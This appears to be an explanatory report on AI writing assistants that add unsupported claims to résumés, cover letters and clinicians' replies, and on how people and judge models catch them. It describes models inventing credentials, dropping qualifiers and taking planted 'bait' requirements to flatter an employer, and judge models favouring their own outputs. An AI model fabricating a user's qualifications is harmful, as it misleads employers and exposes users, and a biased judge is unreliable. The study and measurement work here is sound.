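An assistant can store the right facts, choose the relevant ones and still write "led the annual audit" when the user never said they led it. A person can catch that error by checking the draft before it is sent. A developer can also try to prevent it with prompt rules, such as an instruction not to add facts. A 2026 experiment with résumés compared the two approaches.

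### The résumé experiment

In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) tested an AI system that rewrites a résumé to suit a job advertisement, uses the new résumé to write interview questions, and gives feedback on the candidate's answers. If the system invents a certificate when rewriting the résumé, it may then ask the candidate about it. The published results cover only the rewritten résumés.

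The experiment used ten fictional résumés. Each had a list of its true claims and a list of plausible things the person lacked, such as certificates, tools and languages. Each also came with two job advertisements, one in which the candidate met about 75% of the requirements and one in which they met about 45%. Every advertisement contained one bait requirement that the candidate didn't meet.

Takano compared three conditions. In the first, the model received a plain prompt that neither encouraged nor forbade invention. In the second, the prompt also told the model not to add unsupported facts, strengthen qualifiers, present experience in one field as experience in another, or cover up gaps. In the third, the model received the plain prompt, and Takano then corrected each résumé against the list of true claims. Ten résumés, two advertisements, three repetitions and three conditions made 180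 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the résumés, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from a different company, judged them.

| Condition | Résumés with an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per résumé | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 | 97.6% |
| Prompt rules | 50.0% | 0.92 | 99.2% |
| Human review | 75.0% | 2.82 | 99.4% |

The rules cut unsupported claims by 86%, and the review cut them by 59%. Both kept more than 99% of the true claims. The judge rated the plain résumés slightly higher than those written under the rules for fit with the advertisement (4.88 against 4.55 out of 5). Takano points out that the plain system gained part of that advantage by inventing qualifications the employer wanted.

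Before the review, 47% of the résumés in the third condition implied that the candidate met the baited requirement. After the review, 2% did, compared with 5% under the prompt rules. The bait worked best when it was close to something the candidate had done. For example, the model turned marketing experience into experience in employer branding (promoting a company to potential staff).

### What the reviewer missed

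Takano caught some kinds of error much more reliably than others:

| Kind of error | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Item from the list of absent things | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Altered role, scope or figure | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new claim | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |

The identity errors arose because the résumés deliberately omitted names and contact details, and the model sometimes invented a name to put at the top. A reviewer can hardly miss an invented name. Other errors are harder to notice, because a sentence still reads normally when the word "basic" is dropped, and a plausible new claim looks like the true ones around it. New claims accounted for about two-thirds of the remaining errors.

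Takano concludes that rules and review complement each other, partly because review removed every invented identity, a guarantee that "no prompt achieved". But the résumés written under the rules contained no invented identities either. The difference in bait is also small, at one résumé in 57 after review and three in 57 under the rules. The two methods did leave different errors, since the rules eliminated dropped qualifiers and the reviewer missed almost half of them.

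Using both methods seems sensible, but the experiment didn't test the combination. If a reviewer removed the same 59% of errors from résumés written under the rules, about 0.4 errors per résumé would remain. The actual number may be higher, because most of the errors that got past the rules were new claims, which Takano often missed. A reviewer who seldom finds errors may also read less carefully. Takano treats the 86% fall in errors as an 86% fall in the reviewer's burden, but a reviewer has to read the whole résumé even if it contains only one error.

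The figures for human review come from one reviewer, Takano, who also wrote the study, so they can't show how well people in general would do. Takano worked from a complete list of true claims, followed a fixed checking order and limited sessions to about two and a half hours. Most applicants would be less methodical, but they know their own careers and would probably spot an invented job without a list. The count of unsupported claims also counts an embellished phrase the same as an invented certificate, so "50.0%" doesn't mean half the résumés would seriously mislead an employer.

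### Blended careers and a newer model

People who have worked in two fields face an extra risk, because the model may use one career to inflate the other. Four of the ten résumés combined two specialties, and Takano counted the altered roles and responsibilities in 12 rewritten versions of each. There were 12 changes for a designer who also built websites, 13 for a recruiter with marketing experience, 23 for a graphic designer who had managed IT programmes, and 36 for someone who had practised German law and worked in localisation (adapting products for other languages and countries). The model turned that person's legal work into leadership of localisation programmes.

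With only one résumé per pair of careers, something other than the distance between the fields could explain the pattern. The pattern is still a reason for career changers to check which job each achievement belongs to.

Takano also gave the plain prompt to a newer model, Claude Fable 5, once for each advertisement. Of its 20 résumés, 90.0% contained an unsupported claim (95% interval 69.9% to 97.2%). That is close to the older model's 96.7%, but the other results improved more. The newer model made 4.65 unsupported claims per résumé, invented no identities and took the bait in 10.5% of the cases that Takano could measure. Takano did not test it with prompt rules or a reviewer.

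### Clinicians who edit AI-drafted replies

Doctors and nurses increasingly receive AI drafts of their replies to patients' messages and are responsible for what they send, so their experience shows how people check such drafts as part of a job. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of these drafts, found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of them, edited nearly all of those before sending, and didn't consistently save time.

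Clinicians appear to be good at rejecting drafts with obvious faults. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 messages at Stanford's hospitals and clinics. An AI checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 per draft in the 1,438 they discarded. Incomplete answers, details from the wrong patient's record and wrong names were less common in the drafts clinicians used.

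Some subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, such as failing to refer an urgent problem onwards or leaving out advice about when to seek help. The researchers had expected clinicians to miss such errors. But the largest of these differences was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts. The checker was also unreliable, since its labels exactly matched a physician's for only half of a 100-message sample. The figures also don't show that the errors reached patients, because clinicians could correct a draft before sending it.

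A smaller study, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), observed the editing itself. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change.

| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
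| Drafts the doctors changed | No draft | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time per answer | 52.0 seconds | 27.9 seconds | 46.4 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | No draft | 50.2 seconds | 85.3 seconds |

Direct editing saved time mainly because the doctors left most drafts unchanged. When they did make changes, it took them about as long as writing the answer themselves. They also deleted material far more often than they added it, so a draft can determine what a reply leaves out as well as what it contains.

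The doctors' restraint didn't make the answers worse. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer as more accurate, complete and safe than those written from scratch. The answers written from scratch averaged about 90 characters, compared with more than 330 for the AI-assisted ones, which probably explains some of the difference in completeness.

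Some of the answers nevertheless differed from what the doctor would have advised. One doctor normally advised patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but left "one week" in a draft because it was "not completely wrong". The answer may have been medically acceptable, but it wasn't that doctor's advice. By the same standard, someone with basic QuickBooks skills might approve "proficient in QuickBooks".

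### How much editing a draft needs

Even a competent draft may be far from what a particular person wants to write. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing load of AI drafts by comparing them with replies that clinicians at Dartmouth's health system and other experts had written to the same patient messages. Suppose a draft has D sentences, the clinician's reply has R, and M of them match. The score is then

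2M / (D + R).

A ten-sentence draft that shares two sentences with a four-sentence reply scores 4/14, or 0.29. To turn the draft into the reply, the clinician would delete eight sentences and write two.

The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues describe as a 25–26% reduction in edits. The reduction is measured against deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. In the example, that would take 14 edits, and ten edits are 29% fewer. A clinician who started with a blank page would have only four sentences to write. The score therefore doesn't show that a draft saves a quarter of the work of writing, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one.

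When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24, about the same as the best models. Two experts can evidently answer the same message well and still say different things. So even when a draft contains no errors, the person who signs it has to check that it says what they want to say.

The drafts were especially lacking in questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but only 2% of the drafts from three small models included such questions before the researchers adapted the models to the task. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, published in July 2026, describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and constantly felt sick. The draft said that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who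 only looked for mistakes in the draft's advice might not have thought to ask.

These scores are estimates, and the Dartmouth team has not yet measured how long clinicians spend editing. One of the researchers, Sarah Preum, worries that doctors will end up "playing AI janitor". Her colleague Tim Burdick guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content.

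Better information can reduce the need for changes. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. The clinicians thought about 70% of the drafts needed no editing when the system had first searched the hospital's records for relevant details, compared with about 28% of drafts from the commercial records software. But the researchers caution that clinicians may still have to verify a draft they don't change, and the study didn't measure how long that takes.

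### Automation bias

People tend to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this automation bias and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Someone checking a letter about themselves may therefore discount their own memory when it contradicts the draft.

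The eye doctors' experience suggests how this happens. A doctor writing from scratch has to decide how long a patient should wait before washing their hair, while a doctor reading a draft only has to decide whether "one week" is wrong enough to change. Leaving it takes no effort, and each small difference seems too minor to fix. One doctor said the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that measures the effect more clearly. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists were less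 affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures don't carry over directly to letters, because a mammogram rating is a single judgement and a letter contains many. The review considers it plausible that fluent AI writing makes the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Automation bias also doesn't account for every missed error. Takano didn't review résumés by human writers for comparison, so fatigue or ordinary oversight could explain the same misses.

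Good drafts still need careful checking. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners writing audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. Good drafts more than halved the time the beginners needed, but the beginners could still miss subtle inaccuracies or stick to the draft's wording. Developers should therefore be careful about treating unedited drafts as a sign of success. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a reviewer may make few changes because the draft is accurate or because they haven't examined it closely.

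### A checking order

People who are told only to "review the draft" are left to notice whatever happens to stand out. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends teaching clinicians a consistent routine instead. The researchers studied changes to 200 clinical notes that AI had drafted from recorded appointments. Clinicians corrected names, doses and details of tests, and they often made firm statements more cautious, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". The researchers want the routine to prioritize details like these, where a small change can alter the meaning.

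The checking order below applies the same idea to text written in a user's name. It draws on the errors that reviewers missed in these studies and on Takano's order, which started with numbers and ended with the requirements in the advertisement.

| Check | Example from the bakery letter | What software can do | What only the user can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identities | The names of the bakery and the employer | Compare names with those supplied | Whether the letter is going to the right person |
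| 2. Numbers | "Cut invoicing errors by 30%" | Flag figures that the user never gave | Whether "two years" is still correct |
| 3. Credentials | "Certified accountant" | Flag qualifications missing from the user's facts | Whether they have passed the exam since |
| 4. Qualifiers | "QuickBooks" without "basic" | Flag limiting words that have disappeared | Whether a different word is fair |
| 5. New claims | "I work well under pressure" | Flag sentences that match no fact | Whether it is true and they want to say it |
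| 6. Commitments | "I will start on 1 March" | Flag promises and statements of agreement | Whether they agree to it |
| 7. What the recipient hopes to read | Payroll experience, if the advertisement asks for it | Show which sentences answer each requirement | Whether their experience really meets it |

The first three checks are quick, because the applicant can usually recognise a wrong name, figure or certificate at a glance. Qualifiers and new claims need more time. Takano missed nearly half of both, even with a list of facts and a fixed order, so a single read-through isn't reliable. Commitments, opinions and wishes need a separate check, because they can be consistent with every fact and still not be what the applicant wants to say.

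In the last check, the applicant reads the advertisement first and then looks for each requirement in the letter. The sentences that best match the advertisement deserve the most suspicion, because a model writing to please the reader is most likely to invent those. Takano's review also ended with the advertisement, which may explain why so little of the bait remained. The same check works for other kinds of writing. A landlord reading a complaint may hope it says that the leak is minor or that the tenant can wait, and a draft written to sound reasonable might concede either point.

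No study has compared this order with an unstructured read. Its main advantage is that it replaces one vague question with several specific ones. An applicant asked "Did you lead the audit?" has to recall a fact, while one asked "Does this look right?" can easily accept anything that isn't completely wrong.

### Dividing the work between software and the user

Software is well suited to comparisons that people find tedious. Once an assistant has linked each sentence to a supplied fact, it can show the two side by side and highlight the difference between "helped prepare" and "led". Takano recommends using software this way to catch dropped qualifiers and new claims, though the experiment didn't test it. The software will raise some false alarms, such as flagging "introductory QuickBooks" for losing the word "basic" when the meaning hasn't changed.

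The assistant also has to keep track of who said what. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, a study based on interviews with 30 clinicians, reports that one reason for editing was that the AI had attributed statements to the wrong speaker. A writing assistant could similarly mistake its own earlier suggestion for something the user said and accept it as support for a claim.

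Finding omissions takes a second pass that starts from the user's facts and looks for each one in the draft. Omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there, as *For the record* explains in a review of AI-drafted medical notes. Automatic reviewers also miss omissions. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that judge models did better when they first listed the facts from a medical consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, their two versions of this method flagged only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

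For the bakery letter, most of that work is already done, because the applicant's facts fit on a short list. Software can show which ones the draft leaves out, such as the wish for day shifts. The applicant then decides whether to accept each omission. They may prefer to discuss shifts at an interview, but they are less likely to want "part-time" left out.

Corrections can introduce new errors. One of Takano's reviews added an unsupported claim to a résumé that had none. In the eye doctors' study, the model carried out five instructions incorrectly, once deleting the second sentence when the doctor had asked it to remove the third. The interface highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice the mistakes. An assistant that revises a letter after the applicant has checked it should also highlight its changes, and ask the applicant to approve the changed sentences before sending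 anything.

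## Measuring faithfulness to the user's information

A developer who changes a model, a prompt or a memory system needs to know whether the change made the assistant more faithful. To find out, the developer has to score many letters by the same rules, since reading a few isn't enough, and measure how often the scorer is wrong.

### Scoring one letter

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the evidence. List what the user supplied before the model writes anything, and don't add to the list afterwards.
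2. Split the output into claims, keeping every qualifier.
3. Label each claim by comparing it with the list.
4. Count the labels.
5. Validate the labels. Have a person label a sample without seeing the first set of labels, then compare the two.

For the bakery letter, the evidence is the applicant's eight facts. The job advertisement is also in the model's input, but it describes the person the employer wants, so it isn't evidence about the applicant. Suppose a draft makes ten claims:

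| Claim in the draft | Label |
|---|---|
| I am a bookkeeper at a bakery | Grounded |
| I work there part-time | Grounded |
| I have been there for two years | Grounded |
| I can start in March | Grounded |
| I would like day shifts | Grounded |
| I am used to working with figures | One-step inference |
| I hope to build a career in accounting | One-step inference |
| I am proficient in QuickBooks | Unsupported |
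| I led the annual audit | Unsupported |
| I am a certified accountant | Unsupported |

Strict support counts only the grounded claims, so the letter scores 50%. Lenient support also counts the one-step inferences, which raises the score to 70%. The other 30% is the unsupported rate, equivalent to MirageBench's over-inference rate.

These percentages depend on how the scorer splits the text. A scorer who treats "part-time bookkeeper at a bakery for two years" as one claim counts eight claims instead of ten, and three of them are grounded. Strict support falls to 37.5% and the unsupported rate rises to 37.5%. Polite phrases can inflate strict support. If the letter had ten more sentences like "Thank you for your time" and the scorer counted each as supported, strict support would be 75%. It is safer to leave out sentences that make no checkable claim, split every system's output by the same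 rule, and report the number of unsupported claims as well as the percentage.

Claim retention is the share of the user's own facts that survive in the finished text, so the count starts from those facts rather than from the draft. Five of the applicant's eight facts (62.5%) survive intact. The draft exaggerates the other three, which concern QuickBooks, the audit and an accounting qualification. If a fact counted as retained whenever it appeared in some form, the letter would score 100% despite its three worst errors.

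Takano seems to have used a fairly loose rule in the résumé experiment. The judge model counted a claim as retained if its substance was present, even if reworded. Résumés from the plain prompt scored 97.6% for retention, yet the same judge found 81 altered claims in the 60 résumés. A stricter rule would also require the résumé to keep the claim's qualifier and the person's role.

### What each measure misses

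Measuring only support would reward empty letters, as training only on supported sentences can. An empty draft would score poorly on retention, but a draft with all eight facts and ten invented ones would get a perfect score.

Usefulness needs its own score, because a bare list of the eight facts would score perfectly on both measures but no employer would want to read it. Takano had the judge rate each résumé from 1 to 5 for fit with the advertisement, specificity and readability, without considering accuracy. Résumés from the plain prompt averaged 4.91, compared with 4.86 after human review and 4.77 under the prompt rules. Some of the plain prompt's lead came from invented qualifications, so a usefulness score can mislead unless the support score appears next to it.

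Even a useful, well-supported letter may not express what the applicant means. "I hope to build a career in accounting" is a fair inference about someone studying for an accounting certificate, but this applicant may be studying to run their own bakery. Nobody could learn that from the eight facts, so measuring whether the letter matches the applicant's intent requires asking them.

The developer also has to decide how to combine the results from many letters. Suppose system A puts one unsupported claim in every second letter, while system B writes nine clean letters out of ten and puts ten unsupported claims in the other one. B has a larger share of clean letters (90% against 50%), but A has fewer unsupported claims per letter (0.5 against 1). If users send letters without checking them and one false credential can lose someone a job, the share of clean letters is probably the better measure.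 The number of unsupported claims per letter is a better measure of how much a reviewer will have to correct.

The share of clean documents also depends on length. If each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a ten-claim letter has a 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% chance of being clean, but a fifty-claim résumé has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance. When nearly every document has an error, a system can remove many errors without changing the share of clean documents much. Takano used errors per résumé as the main measure because 96.7% of the résumés from the plain prompt contained at least one error.

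### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark applies the whole-document approach on a large scale. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 tasks, 859 of which are kept private so that developers can't prepare a model for all of them. The other 860 are public. Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a human-written request, and an instruction that generally tells the model to use only the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, and the requests ask for answers, summaries or rewrites.

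Judge models score each response in two steps. They first reject responses that don't address the request. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with the document but doesn't explain the fall. The judges then decide whether the prompt supports the response, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail. The final score is the share of responses that pass both steps, averaged over the judges.

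The original version used three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and rejected a response in the first pass only if all three agreed. Even this lenient filter lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

Jacovi and colleagues chose the judges' instructions by comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels on about 400 responses. The table compares asking for one verdict on the whole response with asking for a label on every sentence.

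| Judge | Unsupported responses accepted, one verdict | Unsupported responses accepted, sentence labels | Supported responses rejected, one verdict | Supported responses rejected, sentence labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 56.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.5% | 32.3% | 1.2% | 17.2% |

Labelling each sentence caught far more unsupported responses, which is good evidence for scoring letters claim by claim. It also caused more false alarms, especially with Claude, for which the researchers chose a different prompt. The three final judges still accepted 32% to 56% of the unsupported responses, but the exact rates are uncertain because the sample contained only about 60 such responses.

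### The revised version and its scores

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, with the same tasks, a revised prompt and two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The benchmark belongs to a suite whose other three benchmarks test answering questions about images, searching the web and recalling facts. Kaggle hosts the leaderboard, holds the private tasks and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

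These are some of the grounding scores from the launch:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Newer models don't necessarily keep to a document better than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score for the whole suite but did worse on grounding than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 was almost 20 points behind GPT-5. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked GPT-5.2 first with 76.17% in March 2026, before developers released GPT-6 Astra and other models later that year.

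Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a leaderboard for the original benchmark, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, nearly 14 points above that model's score in the revised version. The tasks are the same, so the new judges and prompt probably explain much of the difference, although the two figures may come from different releases of the model.

### What FACTS Grounding can't show about personal data

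The documents in FACTS Grounding average 2,500 tokens, and people wrote the requests so that a model could answer them from the document. The bakery applicant's eight facts fit into a few lines, and a cover letter usually needs more. A model may be good at condensing a long report and still invent achievements when it has too little material. The researchers also removed creative-writing tasks and told the request writers to avoid any request that required interpreting an author's intent.

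The benchmark's definition of support would be too broad for a letter. Under it, a claim can rest on anything in the prompt, which works when the prompt contains one document and a question about it. If the prompt also contained a job advertisement asking for a certified accountant, a judge might take the advertisement as support for calling the user a certified accountant.

A more basic limit is that the benchmark always has a document to check the answer against. When the subject is the user's own life, the supplied information is incomplete, and only the user knows whether "I also handle payroll" is true or whether they want an employer to read it. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a response keeps the details it was given, so a response could address the request, as required, and still drop a word like "part-time".

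A low score is a reason to be wary of a model, but a high score doesn't show that the model will avoid inventing details to fill gaps in a person's history. Testing that requires short, incomplete sets of personal facts and some requests that those facts can't satisfy.

### Sampling error

Under the prompt rules, Takano's judge flagged 30 of 60 résumés (50%) as containing an unsupported claim, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 62%.

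Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the 60 résumés weren't independent. They came from 20 pairings of a résumé with an advertisement, each run three times, and runs of the same pairing tend to have similar errors. Takano therefore compared conditions by pairing. The share of résumés with an unsupported claim was lower under the prompt rules in 11 pairings and lower after human review in 5, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21). Treating all the résumés as independent would have made the same difference of 50% against 75% look convincing (p of about 0.005). Takano's test is cautious because it ignores the size of each difference, but a developer who reruns the same few test cases many times can easily become overconfident.

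### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A larger sample doesn't correct the judge's errors. To check the judge, Takano labelled 20 résumés without seeing its verdicts, then rechecked the three disputed ones against the originals. The published results imply that 16 of the 20 contained an unsupported claim. The judge caught 15 of those 16, a sensitivity of 93.75%, and cleared three of the other four, a specificity of 75%.

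The résumés that such a judge flags are a mixture of bad ones it caught and good ones it wrongly accused:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the résumés written under the prompt rules, the corrected rate is (0.50 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.9375 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.6875, or about 36%. The correction lowers the rate because the judge wrongly flags a quarter of the good résumés.

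Four good résumés are too few to make that figure reliable. The corrected rate would be 53% if the judge had cleared all four, and zero if it had cleared only two. The 95% interval for the specificity is roughly 30% to 95%. Applying the same formula to the plain prompt's 96.7% gives an impossible 104%, which also suggests that the estimated error rates are too rough to use.

A judge's error rates may also differ between the systems it compares. In this check, the judge's one false alarm was on a résumé written under the prompt rules, and its one miss was on a plain-prompt résumé that Takano had not yet corrected. With so few cases, this could be coincidence, but the same correction may not suit every condition.

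It takes roughly 140 good documents to measure a specificity of about 90% to within five percentage points, and about 35 to measure it to within ten. A random sample may contain very few good documents, since only two of the 60 plain-prompt résumés were clean. Developers can get more by having people correct drafts until every claim has support. Until they have enough, they should publish the uncorrected rate and the number of good and bad examples used to estimate the judge's error rates.

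Checking individual claims provides more examples from the same number of documents. For their human check of 400 claims, Sun and colleagues also reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The sample had 100 claims from each of the four classes the judge assigned, so chance agreement was 25%, and the observed agreement of 89.75% gives a kappa of 0.863. On whether a claim was acceptable, chance agreement was 50%, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.90. Of the 41 disagreements, 29 were between neighbouring classes.

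But equal samples from each class don't match the benchmark as a whole, where stereotypes made up only about a tenth of the claims. Developers who use this kind of sample to correct an overall rate first have to weight each class by its share of all the claims.

### Automatic checkers

A judge can get the overall rate of unsupported responses nearly right while misjudging many individual responses. Cheng and colleagues tested the revised benchmark's judges on 320 responses with human labels. Their published rates imply that 68 of these responses, or 21%, were unsupported.

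| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75 (23%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 115 (36%) |

Gemini's total was close to the correct one only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. More than half of the responses it flagged were fine. A developer might use such a judge to track an average over time, but its flags alone aren't reliable enough for choosing which letters to hold back.

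Simple accuracy doesn't show this weakness. A judge that approved every response would have been right 79% of the time, more often than Gemini (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), while catching no errors. Cheng and colleagues instead chose the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on supported and unsupported responses, weighting both groups equally.

The balance between the two kinds of mistake also depends on the judge's prompt. In one of the tests by Valjakka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the human labels on 35 of 300 answers, 17 in one direction and 18 in the other, so its overall rate was very close to the human rate. The small model Gemma 2 9B missed the human rate by 9 percentage points in one direction with one prompt, and by 15 points in the opposite direction with another. A developer who rewords a judge's prompt partway through a project could mistake the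 resulting shift for a change in the assistant, and should therefore rescore the earlier drafts.

Developers can also use a dedicated checker, such as the one described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*. It takes a candidate answer and a list of facts, so it suits a numbered list like the bakery applicant's. Each fact can have attributes, which a developer could use to record who stated it and when.

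Jacovi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that specialised checkers either handled only short inputs or could not do the reasoning that some claims require. The limit on input length hardly matters for eight facts, but the limit on reasoning might matter when a checker has to tell "helped prepare" from "led". The five checkers that Goo and colleagues compared disagreed widely, so a developer should test any checker on altered qualifiers and roles before relying on it.

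### Judges that favour their own family

A judge model may give higher scores to its own writing or to that of related models. Jacovi and colleagues found that their three judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average, which was one reason they used several judges. This raw difference doesn't prove favouritism, because a strong judge may also write better responses.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two explanations by using human ratings as a measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same models then scored the answers for faithfulness, completeness and four other qualities. Three trained people rated each answer on the same scales. In simplified form, the researchers modelled a judge's score as

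baseline + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it).

Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the baseline is zero. If people give two answers the same score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to another company's answer and 0.65 to its own. The extra 0.25 is bias, because people rated the answers equally.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. All nine models are now old, so the study is better evidence that judges can be biased than of how biased current judges are.

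Faithfulness benchmarks also carry this risk. When the revised FACTS Grounding launched, the four top-scoring models came from Google and OpenAI, which also made the two judges, and both judges scored their own responses. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and o3 did worse than several Claude models, so a bias toward related models can't explain the whole ranking. In MirageBench, where Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge, the related Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest over-inference rate, just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human check covered about 33 claims per model, too few to reveal a small bias.

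Takano avoided the problem by using a judge from a different company. A developer comparing models from all the leading companies can't always do this, but can use judges from several companies, report each judge's scores separately, and have people label a sample of each model's output.

### Asking users what they meant

None of these judges can tell whether a letter expresses what the applicant wanted to say. Asking applicants whether they are happy with the letter is a weak test, as writers' approval of AI versions in Röttger and colleagues' political experiment showed.

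It is better to ask some of the questions before the user sees a draft. The applicant could write down what they want the employer to believe about them, what they are asking for, and what they don't want to mention or promise. The draft can't have influenced these answers, so they give the scorer an independent record of what the applicant intended.

Afterwards, the applicant can label each claim separately, outside the letter, with one of four responses: "true, and I want to say it", "true, but leave it out", "not true" or "not sure". In the worked example, they might approve the bakery job, the part-time hours, the two years, the March start and being used to figures. They might save day shifts for the interview and reject the accounting career and the three exaggerations. Five of the ten claims would then match their intent. Strict support was also 50%, but the two measures count different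 sets of claims.

Some meanings come from the letter as a whole. The applicant might approve "two years at a bakery" on its own without noticing that the letter never mentions the job is part-time. To catch this, the developer can show the letter to someone who knows nothing else about the applicant, have them write down what they think it claims and promises, and ask the applicant to correct the list.

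Users will still miss some errors. To estimate how many, the developer can run a test in which nobody sends the letters, plant a few errors in them, and tell participants about those errors afterwards. If users catch six of ten planted errors and also report three real ones, the letters probably contained about 3 / 0.6 = 5 real errors. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as noticeable as real ones, so the planted errors should include missing qualifiers as well as invented certificates.

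Developers need to ask about permission separately, because someone can approve every sentence of a letter without wanting the assistant to send it. They can ask users what they think they have authorised, for which occasions and until when, and compare the answers with what the assistant would do. The test should include users who accepted an offer and users who ignored it, as in Chen and colleagues' paired scoring.
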